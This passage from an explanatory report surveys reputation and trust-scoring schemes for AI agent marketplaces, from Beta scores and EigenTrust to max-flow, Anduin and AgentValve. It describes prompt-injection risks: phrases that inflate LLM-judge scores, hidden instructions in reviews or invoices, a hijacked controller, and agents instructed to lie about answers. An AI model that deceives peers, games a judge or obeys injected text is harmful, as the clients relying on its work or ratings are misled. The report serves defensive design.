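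Collusion is a more serious problem. If all the raters agree to write "good" whatever happens, each earns $9.78 every time, which is more than honest raters earn. A lone rater who breaks the agreement by reporting a bad job gets only $8.40. If the directory matched Foxglove's 40 accounts with one another, it would pay the operator about $391 for their false ratings.

A later version by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) pays two raters for agreeing about the same job and deducts money when they also agree about different jobs. Writing "good" every time then earns nothing. But raters can agree to praise Foxglove and condemn Newbury. Their reports then match on every job and differ between jobs, so they can still earn more than honest clients, whose experiences sometimes differ. The rule would also pay raters that run on the same language model for their shared errors. The directory can randomly pair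 raters from different operators. It can also have a specialist check a sample of jobs, then base the raters' pay for those jobs on the specialist's findings.

### Language models as raters

Payments aside, language models may be poor raters. Reid and colleagues warn that the models give praise too much weight when they combine reports, but the study cited for this measured only the tone of agents' gossip. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents form opinions of one another from their own dealings and from gossip. In one experiment, 20 GPT-4o mini agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme. The researchers had described some of the agents as self-interested and others as public-spirited. Over five runs, a text classifier rated about 90% of the gossip as positive.

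That may have been mostly accurate, since about 85% of the agents were taking part by the end. Ren and colleagues did not compare the messages with the conduct they described or test how a model summarises a mix of praise and complaints. They ran other models only in a different game, for which they reported cooperation but not the tone of the gossip. One sample message called an agent's "perspective on the program" remarkable, which praises the agent's attitude but gives a relying party little information about what it did.

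The prompts may also have influenced the tone. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain with little distortion, and attributed this result to an instruction in the original prompt to be as accurate as possible.

So the evidence that models over-weight praise is weak, although the risk is plausible. In RepuNet, removing gossip lowered participation in the energy programme only from 85% to 81%, whereas removing reputations and keeping gossip lowered it to 29%. But those agents could also learn from their own dealings, and the importer has never dealt with Foxglove. A directory can reduce the risk of over-weighting praise by asking raters for specific facts, such as whether customs accepted the code. Reid and colleagues also recommend rewarding negative reports.

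Models can also judge an agent's work. This removes the client's fear of retaliation, but the work can contain text written to influence the judge. Raina, Liusie and Gales showed in 2024 that adding short phrases to an answer could inflate the score a model gave it, and that judges were more vulnerable when they gave an absolute score than when they compared two answers. An agent could add such a phrase to everything it delivers. Comparing two agents' work on the same task would make this harder, but the client would have to pay for the job twice.

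Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models also tend to favour their own writing. In Prakash's test with real models, Claude Sonnet marked answers that included its own. Any favouritism should have helped the strategy of always using Sonnet, yet that strategy only tied with random choice.

### Keeping the written evidence

A rating of 0.6 could mean that an agent was slow, or that it was fast but stole a file. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) therefore has agents exchange open-ended written judgements, which can convey context that a number leaves out. Two other proposals would keep such evidence in a lasting record.

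*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1, based on written descriptions of each level, and a weight for the strength of the evidence. Ratings based on direct use count fully, and those based on inspection without use count half. Raters can add their reasons, the kind of failure and measurements such as cost. Cairn never deletes a report, and it rejects any automatic summary that cites nonexistent reports.

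To make rating cheap, Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that has a small model judge each tool call. The content being judged could manipulate the model, so its instructions tell it to give zero to any content that tries to issue commands. This works only if the model detects the attempt, and it could penalize an honest agent, for example one that accurately translated an invoice containing a hidden instruction.

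Chard and colleagues tested Cairn in three ways:

- They simulated honest, faulty and lying agents. Slanderers who gave every peer zero did little harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents. Blocking low-rated agents also backfired. Liars that got no work received no new ratings, and detection fell from almost perfect to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means catching every liar without accusing anyone honest.
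- They searched 933 real reports about 218 tools and data sources, using descriptions of past tasks. The one that the agent had actually used appeared in the top five results 65% of the time. For those with mostly negative reports, the figure was only 34%.
- They had a model judge three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. The judge gave 73% of the agents an average above 0.65 and 10% an average below 0.35. These marks had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site.

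The search finds praise more easily than complaints, even when raters don't flatter agents, because a description of a successful job resembles the next client's request more closely than a complaint does. A client who finds no warning about Foxglove therefore should not conclude that it is safe.

The Moltbook result is harder to interpret because nobody checked which agents were trustworthy. A second model marked 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first judge, but both could have made the same errors. Chard and colleagues did not test Sybil attacks, which matter a great deal because the system fails once honest raters lose their majority.

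Raters in Cairn also decide for themselves how strong their evidence is, so a liar can claim full weight. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) instead proposes basing the weight on how the work was verified. It ranks automated inspection of code below running tests, and tests below expert review that actively looks for failures. Each agent would have a separate record for each type of task, and a blockchain would hold cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence so that nobody could quietly remove a bad result.

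AgentReputation gives the example of a client who needs a security audit of a contract that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, plus ten security jobs that only automated scanners checked. A second agent has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would favour the first agent, but AgentReputation would ignore the debugging jobs and choose the agent with the expert-reviewed audits.

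The example is invented, and Chishti and colleagues have not built or tested the system. They leave open how to measure the strength of a verification method and how to treat newcomers like Newbury. They propose assigning verifiers at random because a verifier could collude with the agents it checks.

Written reviews are riskier than numeric scores because they can contain instructions, and the importer's agent would read them just before deciding whom to pay. Reid and colleagues describe a precaution for untrusted text in general that would suit reviews, in which a separate agent with no power to act paraphrases the text first. The importer's agent could then read the paraphrase, while the original stays on file for a person to inspect.

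## Turning reports into a score

The simplest score is the percentage of reports about an agent that are good, but it doesn't reflect how many reports there are. An agent with a single good report would score 100%, and would rank above Harbour as soon as one of Harbour's clients complained. A better score also depends on how much evidence there is and who supplied it.

### Counting good and bad reports

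Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, deal with small numbers by, in effect, adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to every record. With r good reports and s bad ones, the formula is

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Newbury, with no reports, scores 0.5. An agent with one good report scores 0.67, one with eight good and two bad scores 0.75, and Harbour, with 400 good reports, scores 0.998.

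The imaginary reports come from assuming that each of an agent's jobs has the same unknown probability of going well, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any reports arrive. Bayes' rule then produces a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability is given the reports. The score is the average of that distribution, so a relying party can read it as the chance that the next job will go well. In practice, the probability changes when an operator updates the agent or an attacker hijacks it, so many directories give old reports less weight.

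The curve narrows as evidence accumulates. With eight good reports and two bad, its standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) is 0.12. With 800 good and 200 bad, the score is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The score alone doesn't show this difference. Newbury scores 0.5 because it lacks reports, but an agent with 50 good jobs and 50 bad ones would also score 0.5.

Chard and colleagues therefore publish a confidence value beside each score in Cairn, which uses a version of the Beta formula. Confidence is n / (n + 3), where n is the total weight of the reports. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. Cairn also pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5, so if a competitor gives Newbury the lowest possible rating, Newbury's published score falls only to 0.46.

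A report can be partly good and partly bad. A client who was half satisfied can add 0.5 to each count, and Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports about valuable jobs. Two directories can also merge their records by adding their counts in any order.

Adding up reports is valid only if they are independent and no experience counts twice. If one of Harbour's clients tells three other agents about the stolen files and all four file a report, the directory will count one theft as four. Raters that run on the same language model aren't fully independent either.

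Fabricated reports do the most damage. Twenty fake good reports raise the score of an agent with eight good reports and two bad from 0.75 to 0.91. Foxglove's 40 fake ratings give it 0.98, and if ten victims complained, its score would still be 0.79. Weighting reports by the value of the job helps a little. If the twenty fake reports concerned tiny jobs and counted for 0.05 each, they would raise the score from 0.75 to only 0.77. Foxglove's operator could respond by staging larger sham jobs, but would then pay more in marketplace fees.

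### Discounting second-hand reports

A directory can also count a report for less when it has little reason to trust the rater. Suppose a rater has proved reliable u times and unreliable v times, and now reports r good jobs and s bad ones by some agent. Under the rule that Jøsang and Ismail propose, the r good jobs count as only

r′ = 2ur / [(v + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2u]

The formula for bad jobs is the same, with s in place of r in the numerator. The less the directory trusts the rater, the more uncertain it remains about the agent. It therefore ignores praise from a known liar rather than treating it as evidence that the agent is bad.

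| Rater's own record | What one good report counts for |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 3 reliable, 3 unreliable | 0.29 |
| 3 reliable | 0.50 |
| 5 reliable | 0.63 |
| 1,000 reliable | 0.997 |

If the twenty fabricated reports come from new accounts, they now have zero weight and the score stays at 0.75. But an attacker can prepare the accounts by having each file three accurate reports about other agents. The twenty fabricated reports then count as ten reports, and the score rises to 0.86.

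The score also depends on when the directory applies the discount. Suppose a rater with three reliable reports claims that an agent has done 100 good jobs for it. If the directory discounts the reports one at a time, they count as 50 good jobs and raise the agent's score from 0.75 to 0.95. If it first combines them into a single report of 100 good jobs, they count as about 2.9 and raise the score only to 0.80. When reports are combined first, this rater's total can never exceed 3, however many jobs it claims. In general, the limit is 2u / (v + 2). The directory should therefore combine all of a rater's reports about an agent before discounting them. It should also combine reports from accounts that it knows are controlled by the same operator.

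In Jøsang and Ismail's design, the central server takes the rater's record from its general reputation, which comes from its conduct as a trading partner. This is a flaw, because a brokerage that does excellent customs work could use that reputation to slander Newbury.

### A version for language-model agents

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to groups of agents a reputation scheme designed in the early 2000s for ad-hoc networks, in which devices pass messages to one another without fixed infrastructure. Each agent has a watchdog, a language model that marks every message from a peer as acceptable or not. The agent uses these marks to compute a Beta rating of the peer's conduct, and keeps a separate Beta rating of how reliable the peer's reports about other agents are.

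An agent may ask witnesses about a peer. It then compares each witness's score for the peer with its own:

deviation = difference between the two scores / √(sum of their variances)

A disagreement counts for less when either side has little evidence. If this weighted disagreement reaches a set threshold, the agent lowers its rating of the witness. It ignores the testimony unless it already trusts the witness, and it gives any testimony it accepts a reduced weight.

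Suppose the importer's agent has seen Newbury do eight good jobs and two bad ones, and a competitor falsely claims to have seen 20 bad jobs and no good ones. The scores are 0.75 and 0.05. The deviation is 5.5, which exceeds a threshold of 2, so the agent rejects the claim. But if the agent has never dealt with Newbury, its own score of 0.5 is so uncertain that the deviation is only 1.6, and it accepts the claim. Even at a tenth of full weight, the false report lowers Newbury's score from 0.50 to 0.26. The test is therefore least useful to a relying party with no experience of its own, which most needs second-hand reports.

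The published formulas also seem to contain a mistake, so they are worth checking before implementing the scheme. As written, they record a failed test as 1 but admit witnesses with a high average, which would favour those that fail most often.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Five agents worked on each question, and the researchers told some of them to lie.

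| Liars among the five agents | Correct with reputation | Correct without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |

The gain is large, but it comes from catching the liars' misleading answers to the questions. Li and colleagues report no separate test in which agents lied about one another. Witness reports are optional in the design and absent from the published pseudocode. The paper describes its method of merging testimony as robust to poisoned reports, but the experiment does not establish this.

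The watchdogs could also usually do the task themselves. They ran on the same model as the agents they judged, and a single copy of that model, prompted to reason step by step, scored 83.0% without a network. With three liars, the reputation system therefore did no better than one honest agent working alone. The importer is in a weaker position. It hires a customs agent because it cannot do the work itself, and its watchdog may not recognise a wrong tariff code.

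Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network is vulnerable until the watchdogs have gathered evidence. With their settings, a watchdog stops sending work to a new peer only after catching it in two lies. They suggest carrying ratings over from one session to the next, or giving peers in riskier roles a worse starting score.

### EigenTrust

Discounting reports by the rater's record requires a way to score the raters too. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed computing everyone's score at once. Each agent's score depends on how much other agents trust it, with trust from high-scoring agents counting more. They designed the method to help users of file-sharing networks avoid people who uploaded fake files.

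Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with a partner from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the sum of its results for all partners, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This normalisation stops a rater from gaining influence by filing thousands of reports, but the method discards information. A stranger and a known cheat both get zero, and an agent that has dealt only with mediocre partners must still give them trust that adds up to 1.

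The directory puts these numbers in a table C, with one row for each agent that gives trust and one column for each that receives it. It then repeats the following update until the scores settle:

new t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here t is the list of scores, and C′ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying t by C′ adds up the trust each agent receives, weighted by the scores of the agents who give it. The list p divides a fixed share of trust, a, among agents the directory has decided in advance to trust. An agent with no satisfactory partners passes its trust to this pre-trusted group.

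Take four agents, with a = 0.2. The directory's founders run A, the only pre-trusted agent, and A trusts only B. On balance, B has had nine good jobs from A and one from X, so it gives A 0.9 of its trust and X 0.1. X and Y belong to a fraudster and trust only each other. Each round, the directory computes the new scores from the previous ones:

- A = 0.8 × 0.9 × B + 0.2
- B = 0.8 × A
- X = 0.8 × (0.1 × B + Y)
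- Y = 0.8 × X

| Round | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Settled | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Together, X and Y end up with 15% of all trust, although their only outside support is a tenth of B's trust. If B had not given X that tenth, both would have scored zero.

An agent's score is the proportion of time an inspector would spend with it while following recommendations from agent to agent, with a 20% chance at each step of returning to A instead. The pair scores so high because X and Y recommend only each other, so an inspector who reaches them stays until the next return to A. About 3% of all steps lead from B into the pair, and an average visit lasts five steps, which gives the pair a combined score of about 15%.

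Raising a brings the inspector back sooner. With a = 0.5, the pair gets about 3% of all trust, and with a = 0.1 it gets about 30%. But a higher a also makes the scores depend more on the founders' choice of A and less on the agents' experience in the network. Max-flow scores instead address the problem by capping how much trust can pass through each link.

Adding more fake agents would not help this fraudster. A closed ring of 100 would still get 15% in total, because B's mistaken link is the only link into it from outside. This is a considerable advantage over a simple count, where each fake account adds another report.

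The scores depend heavily on which agents are pre-trusted. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and stress that none may belong to a malicious group. Even if an AI agent's owner is honest, a hidden instruction could change how the agent assigns trust. If one caused A to give all its trust to X instead of B, X and Y would together hold 80% of all trust. The founders could reduce this risk by pre-trusting several agents that run on different models, or by having people check the ratings those agents submit.

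### The 2003 simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network of 63 honest computers, three of them pre-trusted, plus attackers that offered fake files. When colluding attackers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest users' mistakes would have spoiled 5% of downloads even without attackers. Without pre-trusted computers, the attackers could greatly increase their scores by vouching for one another.

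Attackers did better when they also supplied genuine files. In a network with 20 attackers and 53 honest computers, they did the most harm by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. It was more efficient for some attackers to supply only genuine files and pass the trust they earned to partners that supplied only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, the group got around 5,000 fake files downloaded, twice as many as when each attacker mixed genuine and fake files. In the four-agent example, this would mean deliberately planting an agent in B's position.

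These figures are a poor guide to how EigenTrust would perform among AI agents. A simulated user who received a fake file recognised it, gave a bad rating and tried another source, whereas the importer might wait weeks to learn that a tariff code was wrong. A network of AI agents also cannot use the puzzle that Kamvar and colleagues suggested to discourage mass registration, such as reading text in an image, because it was meant to be unsolvable by software.

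### Global or personal scores

EigenTrust and Cairn give everyone the same score for an agent, whereas each agent in Li and colleagues' system computes its own scores for the others. A global score is more useful to the importer, which would have no scores of its own. But an agent can exploit a global score by treating most clients well and cheating a few.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest combining the two:

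personal score = d × global score + (1 − d) × own trust

where d is between 0 and 1. If X had cheated A and d were 0.5, A would halve X's score from 0.08 to 0.04. However, A would also halve the score of any honest agent it had never used, because EigenTrust records strangers and cheats alike as zero. A directory that combines Beta scores can avoid this by adding the relying party's own reports to the shared ones at extra weight. A client with no experience of Newbury then leaves its score unchanged.

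### One score or one per skill

Cairn has separate ratings for accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety and two measures of how much text an agent or tool makes a language model process. Separate ratings help a relying party that needs accurate tariff codes but can wait a day for them. They also prevent an agent that steals files from offsetting a poor safety rating with a good speed rating, as long as the relying party sets a separate minimum for safety.

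Scoring each skill separately leaves less evidence for each score. An agent with 40 reports, all good, has a Beta score of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the reports are spread evenly over eight skills, each skill has five, and its score is 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12. A directory could start each skill at the agent's overall score instead of 0.5, but an agent could then raise its score for difficult jobs by doing easy ones. Starting from the overall score is reasonable for closely related work, such as customs papers for chairs and for tables. An agent should have to earn its score separately for any skill that gives access to money or confidential files.

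### Central or distributed computation

A central directory is simple to run, but whoever controls it can change any score. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* shows a similar danger in Puppeteer, a system in which one central controller directs the other agents. When Li and colleagues gave the controller malicious instructions, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 13.7%. Puppeteer's controller assigns work rather than publishing scores, but a directory whose scores many agents follow would have similar power.

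Kamvar and colleagues spread the computation across the network. A hash function, which turns an identifier into an unpredictable number, assigns several other computers to calculate each member's score, and a majority vote resolves any disagreement. No member calculates its own score or chooses who does. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. But a colluding group that makes up more than 40% of the network could influence the votes, and Kamvar and colleagues assume in their download figures that this does not happen. One operator could reach that share by registering enough agents, so both the scores and the distributed computation need protection against fake identities.

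A compromise is to compute scores centrally but let others check them. Chard and colleagues designed Cairn so that replaying its log of reports reproduces the scores exactly. If a directory published such a log, outsiders could detect an altered score. They would still have to trust the directory to log every report it received.

### Choosing a threshold

A relying party still has to decide what score is high enough. That depends on the cost of accepting a bad agent, L, and the cost of refusing a good one, M. On average, accepting pays when score × M is greater than (1 − score) × L, so the threshold is

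L / (L + M)

Suppose an honest customs agent would save the importer $100 compared with its usual broker, while a dishonest one could use the files to do $5,000 of damage. The threshold is then 5,000/5,100, or 0.980. Newbury fails with 0.5. Foxglove fails with 0.976, though ten more fake accounts would lift it above the threshold. Harbour, which earned its ratings before the hijacking, passes with 0.998.

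Under the Beta formula, n good reports are enough for an agent with no bad ones when n + 1 is greater than L/M. Newbury would need 50 in this case. If tight permissions limited the possible damage to $400, the threshold would fall to 0.8 and Newbury would need only four. For a job where a failure would cost no more than the $100 at stake, one good report would be enough.

Relying parties therefore need different thresholds, but a directory that labels agents simply as trusted or untrusted applies one threshold to everyone. The agents that Li and colleagues tested stop using a peer only when its estimated chance of misbehaving reaches 70%, equivalent to a threshold of 0.3 for good conduct. That is sensible only if refusing a good agent does more than twice as much harm as accepting a bad one. This may be true in a quiz where other agents can correct a wrong answer, but it isn't when an agent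 sends commercial files to a stranger.

The formula works with Beta scores because they estimate a probability, which EigenTrust scores do not. EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the whole network, so the average in a network of 1,000 agents is 0.001, and a low score may mean only that the network is large. A relying party can use EigenTrust scores to rank candidates, but it needs other evidence to decide whether even the best one is good enough.

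Always choosing the candidate with the highest score can also concentrate the work on one candidate. In a simulation with 20 honest computers, Kamvar and colleagues found that one computer would eventually handle almost every request it could answer, and that it was a different computer in each run. Choosing in proportion to scores spread the work out and stopped just as many fake files. They also reserved 10% of choices for computers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a reputation.

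Chard and colleagues found a similar benefit in detecting liars. Blocking low-rated agents had left Cairn with too little new evidence, but choosing agents in proportion to their scores kept detection at 0.94 out of 1. However, this method requires someone to send work to agents that may be dishonest. The importer should not do this with a real container, but it could send Newbury an old invoice that contains no confidential details and whose correct tariff code it already knows, then report the result.

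## Limiting what fake identities and colluding raters can gain

Even if a directory cannot keep out Foxglove's 40 fake accounts, it can choose a scoring rule that limits what they achieve. Simply counting reports does this poorly, and the rules that do it better cannot produce one neutral score for everybody.

### Why a neutral score cannot be Sybil-proof

A reputation function takes a network of ratings and returns a score for each agent. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the agents are or which one is asking. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its position by adding fake identities and inventing ratings among them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that give every agent the same score.

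The proof works by copying the network. Suppose Harbour outranks Foxglove. Foxglove's operator registers one fake identity for every agent in the network and copies every rating among them, so the directory now holds two identical networks with no link between them. Harbour and its copy have identical positions, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. Foxglove's operator now controls an identity that ranks as high as Harbour. If Harbour was at the top and the operator makes 99 copies of the network, a relying party that picks at random among the top-rated agents will pick a fake 99 times in 100.

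The plain Beta score is symmetric. Xia and Wang point out that scores in the style of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, are symmetric too. Charging for identities makes the copy more expensive, but the scoring rule still does not distinguish it from the original.

The solution is to compute trust from a particular starting point, such as the importer. Cheng and Friedman describe functions that follow paths and flows outwards from that point, and give conditions under which they are Sybil-proof. The copied Harbour then scores zero, because no chain of trust leads from the importer to it. But each relying party gets its own scores, so the directory can no longer publish one ranking for everyone.

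Starting from pre-trusted agents, as EigenTrust does, isn't enough by itself to stop colluders from raising their scores. In the earlier four-agent example, the fraudster's agent X reaches a trust score of 0.08 with its fake partner Y, compared with 0.03 without it.

### How max-flow trust works

Max-flow trust gives each link from one agent to another a capacity equal to how much trust the first places in the second. An agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the relying party across all paths combined, without exceeding any link's capacity.

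Suppose the importer has dealt with two freight agents, Quay and Rowan, and that nobody has hijacked Harbour yet.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Importer to Quay | 5 |
| Importer to Rowan | 3 |
| Quay to Harbour | 4 |
| Rowan to Harbour | 2 |
| Quay to Foxglove | 1 |
| Rowan to Foxglove | 1 |
| Foxglove to each of its 1,000 fake identities | 1,000 |

To find Harbour's score, the importer repeatedly looks for a path with spare capacity and fills it:

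1. The path through Quay can carry 4, because its narrowest link is the one from Quay to Harbour. Filling it leaves 1 unit spare between the importer and Quay.
2. The path through Rowan can carry 2, which leaves 1 unit spare between the importer and Rowan.
3. No path to Harbour has any capacity left, so Harbour scores 6.

In a larger network the calculation may also have to reroute some of the earlier flow, but the principle is the same.

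A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the importer from the target. All flow to the target must cross the cut, so it cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. The largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. For Harbour, the smallest cut consists of the two links leading into it, with a capacity of 4 + 2 = 6.

The smallest cut around Foxglove also consists of two links, with a total capacity of 2. All 1,000 fake identities sit behind those links. Foxglove's operator can add more fake identities or raise the capacities between them to a million, but none will score more than 2.

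Together, the 1,000 identities can also receive only 2, because everything they receive has to cross the same two links. But if the importer calculates each identity's score separately, each calculation starts with both links empty, so each identity scores 2 and the scores add up to 2,000.

This difference matters when the importer acts on the scores. Suppose one unit stands for $100, and the importer pays strangers in advance up to the value of their scores. If it checks each identity separately, it could pay $200 to each of the 1,000 fake identities and lose $200,000. If it deducts each payment from the links that supported it, it loses at most $200. Separate scores also distort rankings. No fake identity can overtake Harbour, but an honest agent with a score of 1 would fall from third place to 1,003rd.

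*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) turned this difference into a stricter test. Max-flow passes Cheng and Friedman's test, under which no single fake may score higher than the attacker or overtake an agent that used to rank above the attacker. Stannat and colleagues instead add up the scores of all the attacker's identities and divide the total by the score they would get if merged into one agent. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. Max-flow fails this test because the ratio, about 1,000 in the example, rises with every new account.

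They proved that the same attack works against a wide class of personalised rules. These rules meet four conditions: any chain of positive links gives an agent some score, agents without links affect nobody, swapping the names of two agents (other than the one asking) changes nothing, and a fake identity's score does not fall when the attacker creates another beside it. If each fake scores highly enough to obtain service, the attacker can consume unlimited work after contributing a fixed amount. This proof repaired an earlier one by Seuken and Parkes, who had assumed the attack required no work, although the attacker first had to do some for an honest agent.

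To prevent this, identities behind the same link must share its trust, so each new fake lowers the others' scores. Stannat and colleagues show that this rule, combined with limits on how trust passes along chains and adds up across paths, keeps the attacker's total gain finite. The rule also hurts honest agents, because if Quay vouched for ten good brokers, each might score lower than its work deserved.

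Limiting scores doesn't always limit the harm. Personalised PageRank scores cannot exceed 1, but Stannat and colleagues cite an attack in which a single fake identity lets the attacker obtain unlimited work. They therefore add a separate condition linking scores to the work agents can obtain with them.

The cut argument also applies to collusion between agents with different owners. If Foxglove's operator bribes a genuine brokerage, that brokerage joins the attacker's side of the cut and brings with it all the trust its honest clients have placed in it. Bribing one brokerage can therefore help the attacker more than creating 1,000 fake identities.

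A directory can also look for colluders in the ratings. Marcianò's *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures* flags two agents that give each other high and similar ratings while the rest of the network rates them poorly. In an example with twelve agents, it flagged two pairs whose mutual ratings were around 0.9. It did not flag three honest agents that also rated each other well, because other agents trusted them. However, the thresholds were chosen to suit the example, and colluders could avoid detection by rating each other highly in a ring of three instead of in pairs. The rule might also flag Newbury and its first satisfied client, since neither would have ratings from anyone else.

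### Anduin: using payments as trust links

Max-flow needs capacities that an attacker cannot invent. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes them from payments that agents have already made. All four researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that such a market can resist attacks.

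The payments went through x402, a protocol in which a web server answers an agent's request with a price and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66.1 million of these payments from 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent.

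Anduin rates a candidate provider separately for each buyer. It starts from a provider that the buyer has already paid, finds other customers of that provider, and looks at whom else they have paid. Suppose the importer has paid Quay $4. A second customer has paid Quay $8 and a new candidate $8, and a third customer has paid each of them $1. Anduin's three algorithms rate the candidate differently:

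- Max flow gives it 4, since all the trust has to pass through the importer's own $4.
- Summed flow lets each of the other customers draw on that $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- Amplified flow multiplies the $4 by the number of customers who support the candidate, here two, and lets them share the result. The rating is 8.

The looser versions exist because plain max flow discriminates poorly. It produced ties between candidates for 78% of buyers.

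An attacker can move money between its own accounts for a transaction fee, which Ramji and colleagues set at 1.7 cents. But a fake customer has no capacity until it pays an honest provider that the buyer uses, and it does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that under all three algorithms the attacker's rating cannot exceed the total of these payments. If 1,000 fake customers each pay Quay one cent, they can create a rating of at most $10, the same as one customer who pays Quay $10.

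To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues took 90 days of payments and looked at what buyers did over the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, 813 paid an established provider that was new to them. The researchers checked how often each method had ranked that provider first. They then added a simulated attacker and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given rank. Collaborative filtering, the usual method in online recommendations, counts how many customers of the buyer's known providers have also paid the candidate.

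| Method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 | Cost of first place with the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 | Not reported |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Max flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

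Amplified flow predicted purchases about as well as collaborative filtering and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. For a place in the top 25, the advantage falls to a factor of 11. Ranking by number of payments looks very secure in the third column only because an attacker would need to make about 12.8 million payments to itself, each with a fee, to reach first place. A place in the top ten cost $848 under that method, less than the $1,145 under amplified flow.

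The 20% figure is also an average over buyers who spent very different amounts. One buyer accounted for $12,612 of the group's $41,331 in spending, and an attacker could reach first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of what the buyer had spent. That would be cheap for a thief targeting one rich victim. The other buyers had little to steal, since the average across the whole group was about $51 each. Nobody knows whether the percentages would hold in a market where agents buy customs papers for hundreds of dollars.

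The test measured whether Anduin could predict the next purchase, not whether the providers were any good. A payment to Foxglove counts as support even if the tariff codes turn out to be invented. Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the number of days on which a buyer had paid a provider, rather than the dollars paid, amplified flow ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker would then have to spend time as well as money, but Ramji and colleagues did not estimate what that would cost.

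The ratings also miss some providers. With 90 days of payments, a buyer's list included the provider it went on to choose in 90.7% of cases, but with 15 days it did so in only 70.5%. A buyer with no purchases gets no ratings. A new provider such as Newbury doesn't appear on a buyer's list until a customer with the right connections pays it, and the test excluded any provider with fewer than two customers.

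### AgentValve: limiting payments instead of ranking agents

Anduin advises a buyer but doesn't stop it from paying 1,000 identities with the same rating. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) enforces a limit through a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that refuses any payment the available trust cannot support.

When the importer wants to pay a stranger, its software finds paths with enough combined capacity and submits them to the contract. The contract checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves the capacity, so that no other payment can use it in the meantime. The importer's feedback then decides what happens to the reservation:

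- Positive feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the importer to the provider, equal to the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, releases the capacity and changes nothing else.
- Negative feedback destroys the capacity permanently.

The reservations make the limit apply to all the attacker's identities combined. Zhang and colleagues proved that the money honest agents have at risk at any moment cannot exceed the capacity of the links from honest agents to attackers. In the earlier example, that limit is 2, however many identities Foxglove's operator creates.

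All capacity starts with a few agents, called TrustRoots, that the system assumes to be honest. A new provider can buy its first link from a TrustRoot by paying a fee equal to the capacity it receives, if the TrustRoot's budget allows. This gives Newbury a way in that Anduin lacks. A fraudster can also buy a link, but it gets no more trust than it pays for, and splitting the fee among many identities doesn't help. After buying their first link, providers earn capacity from satisfied clients.

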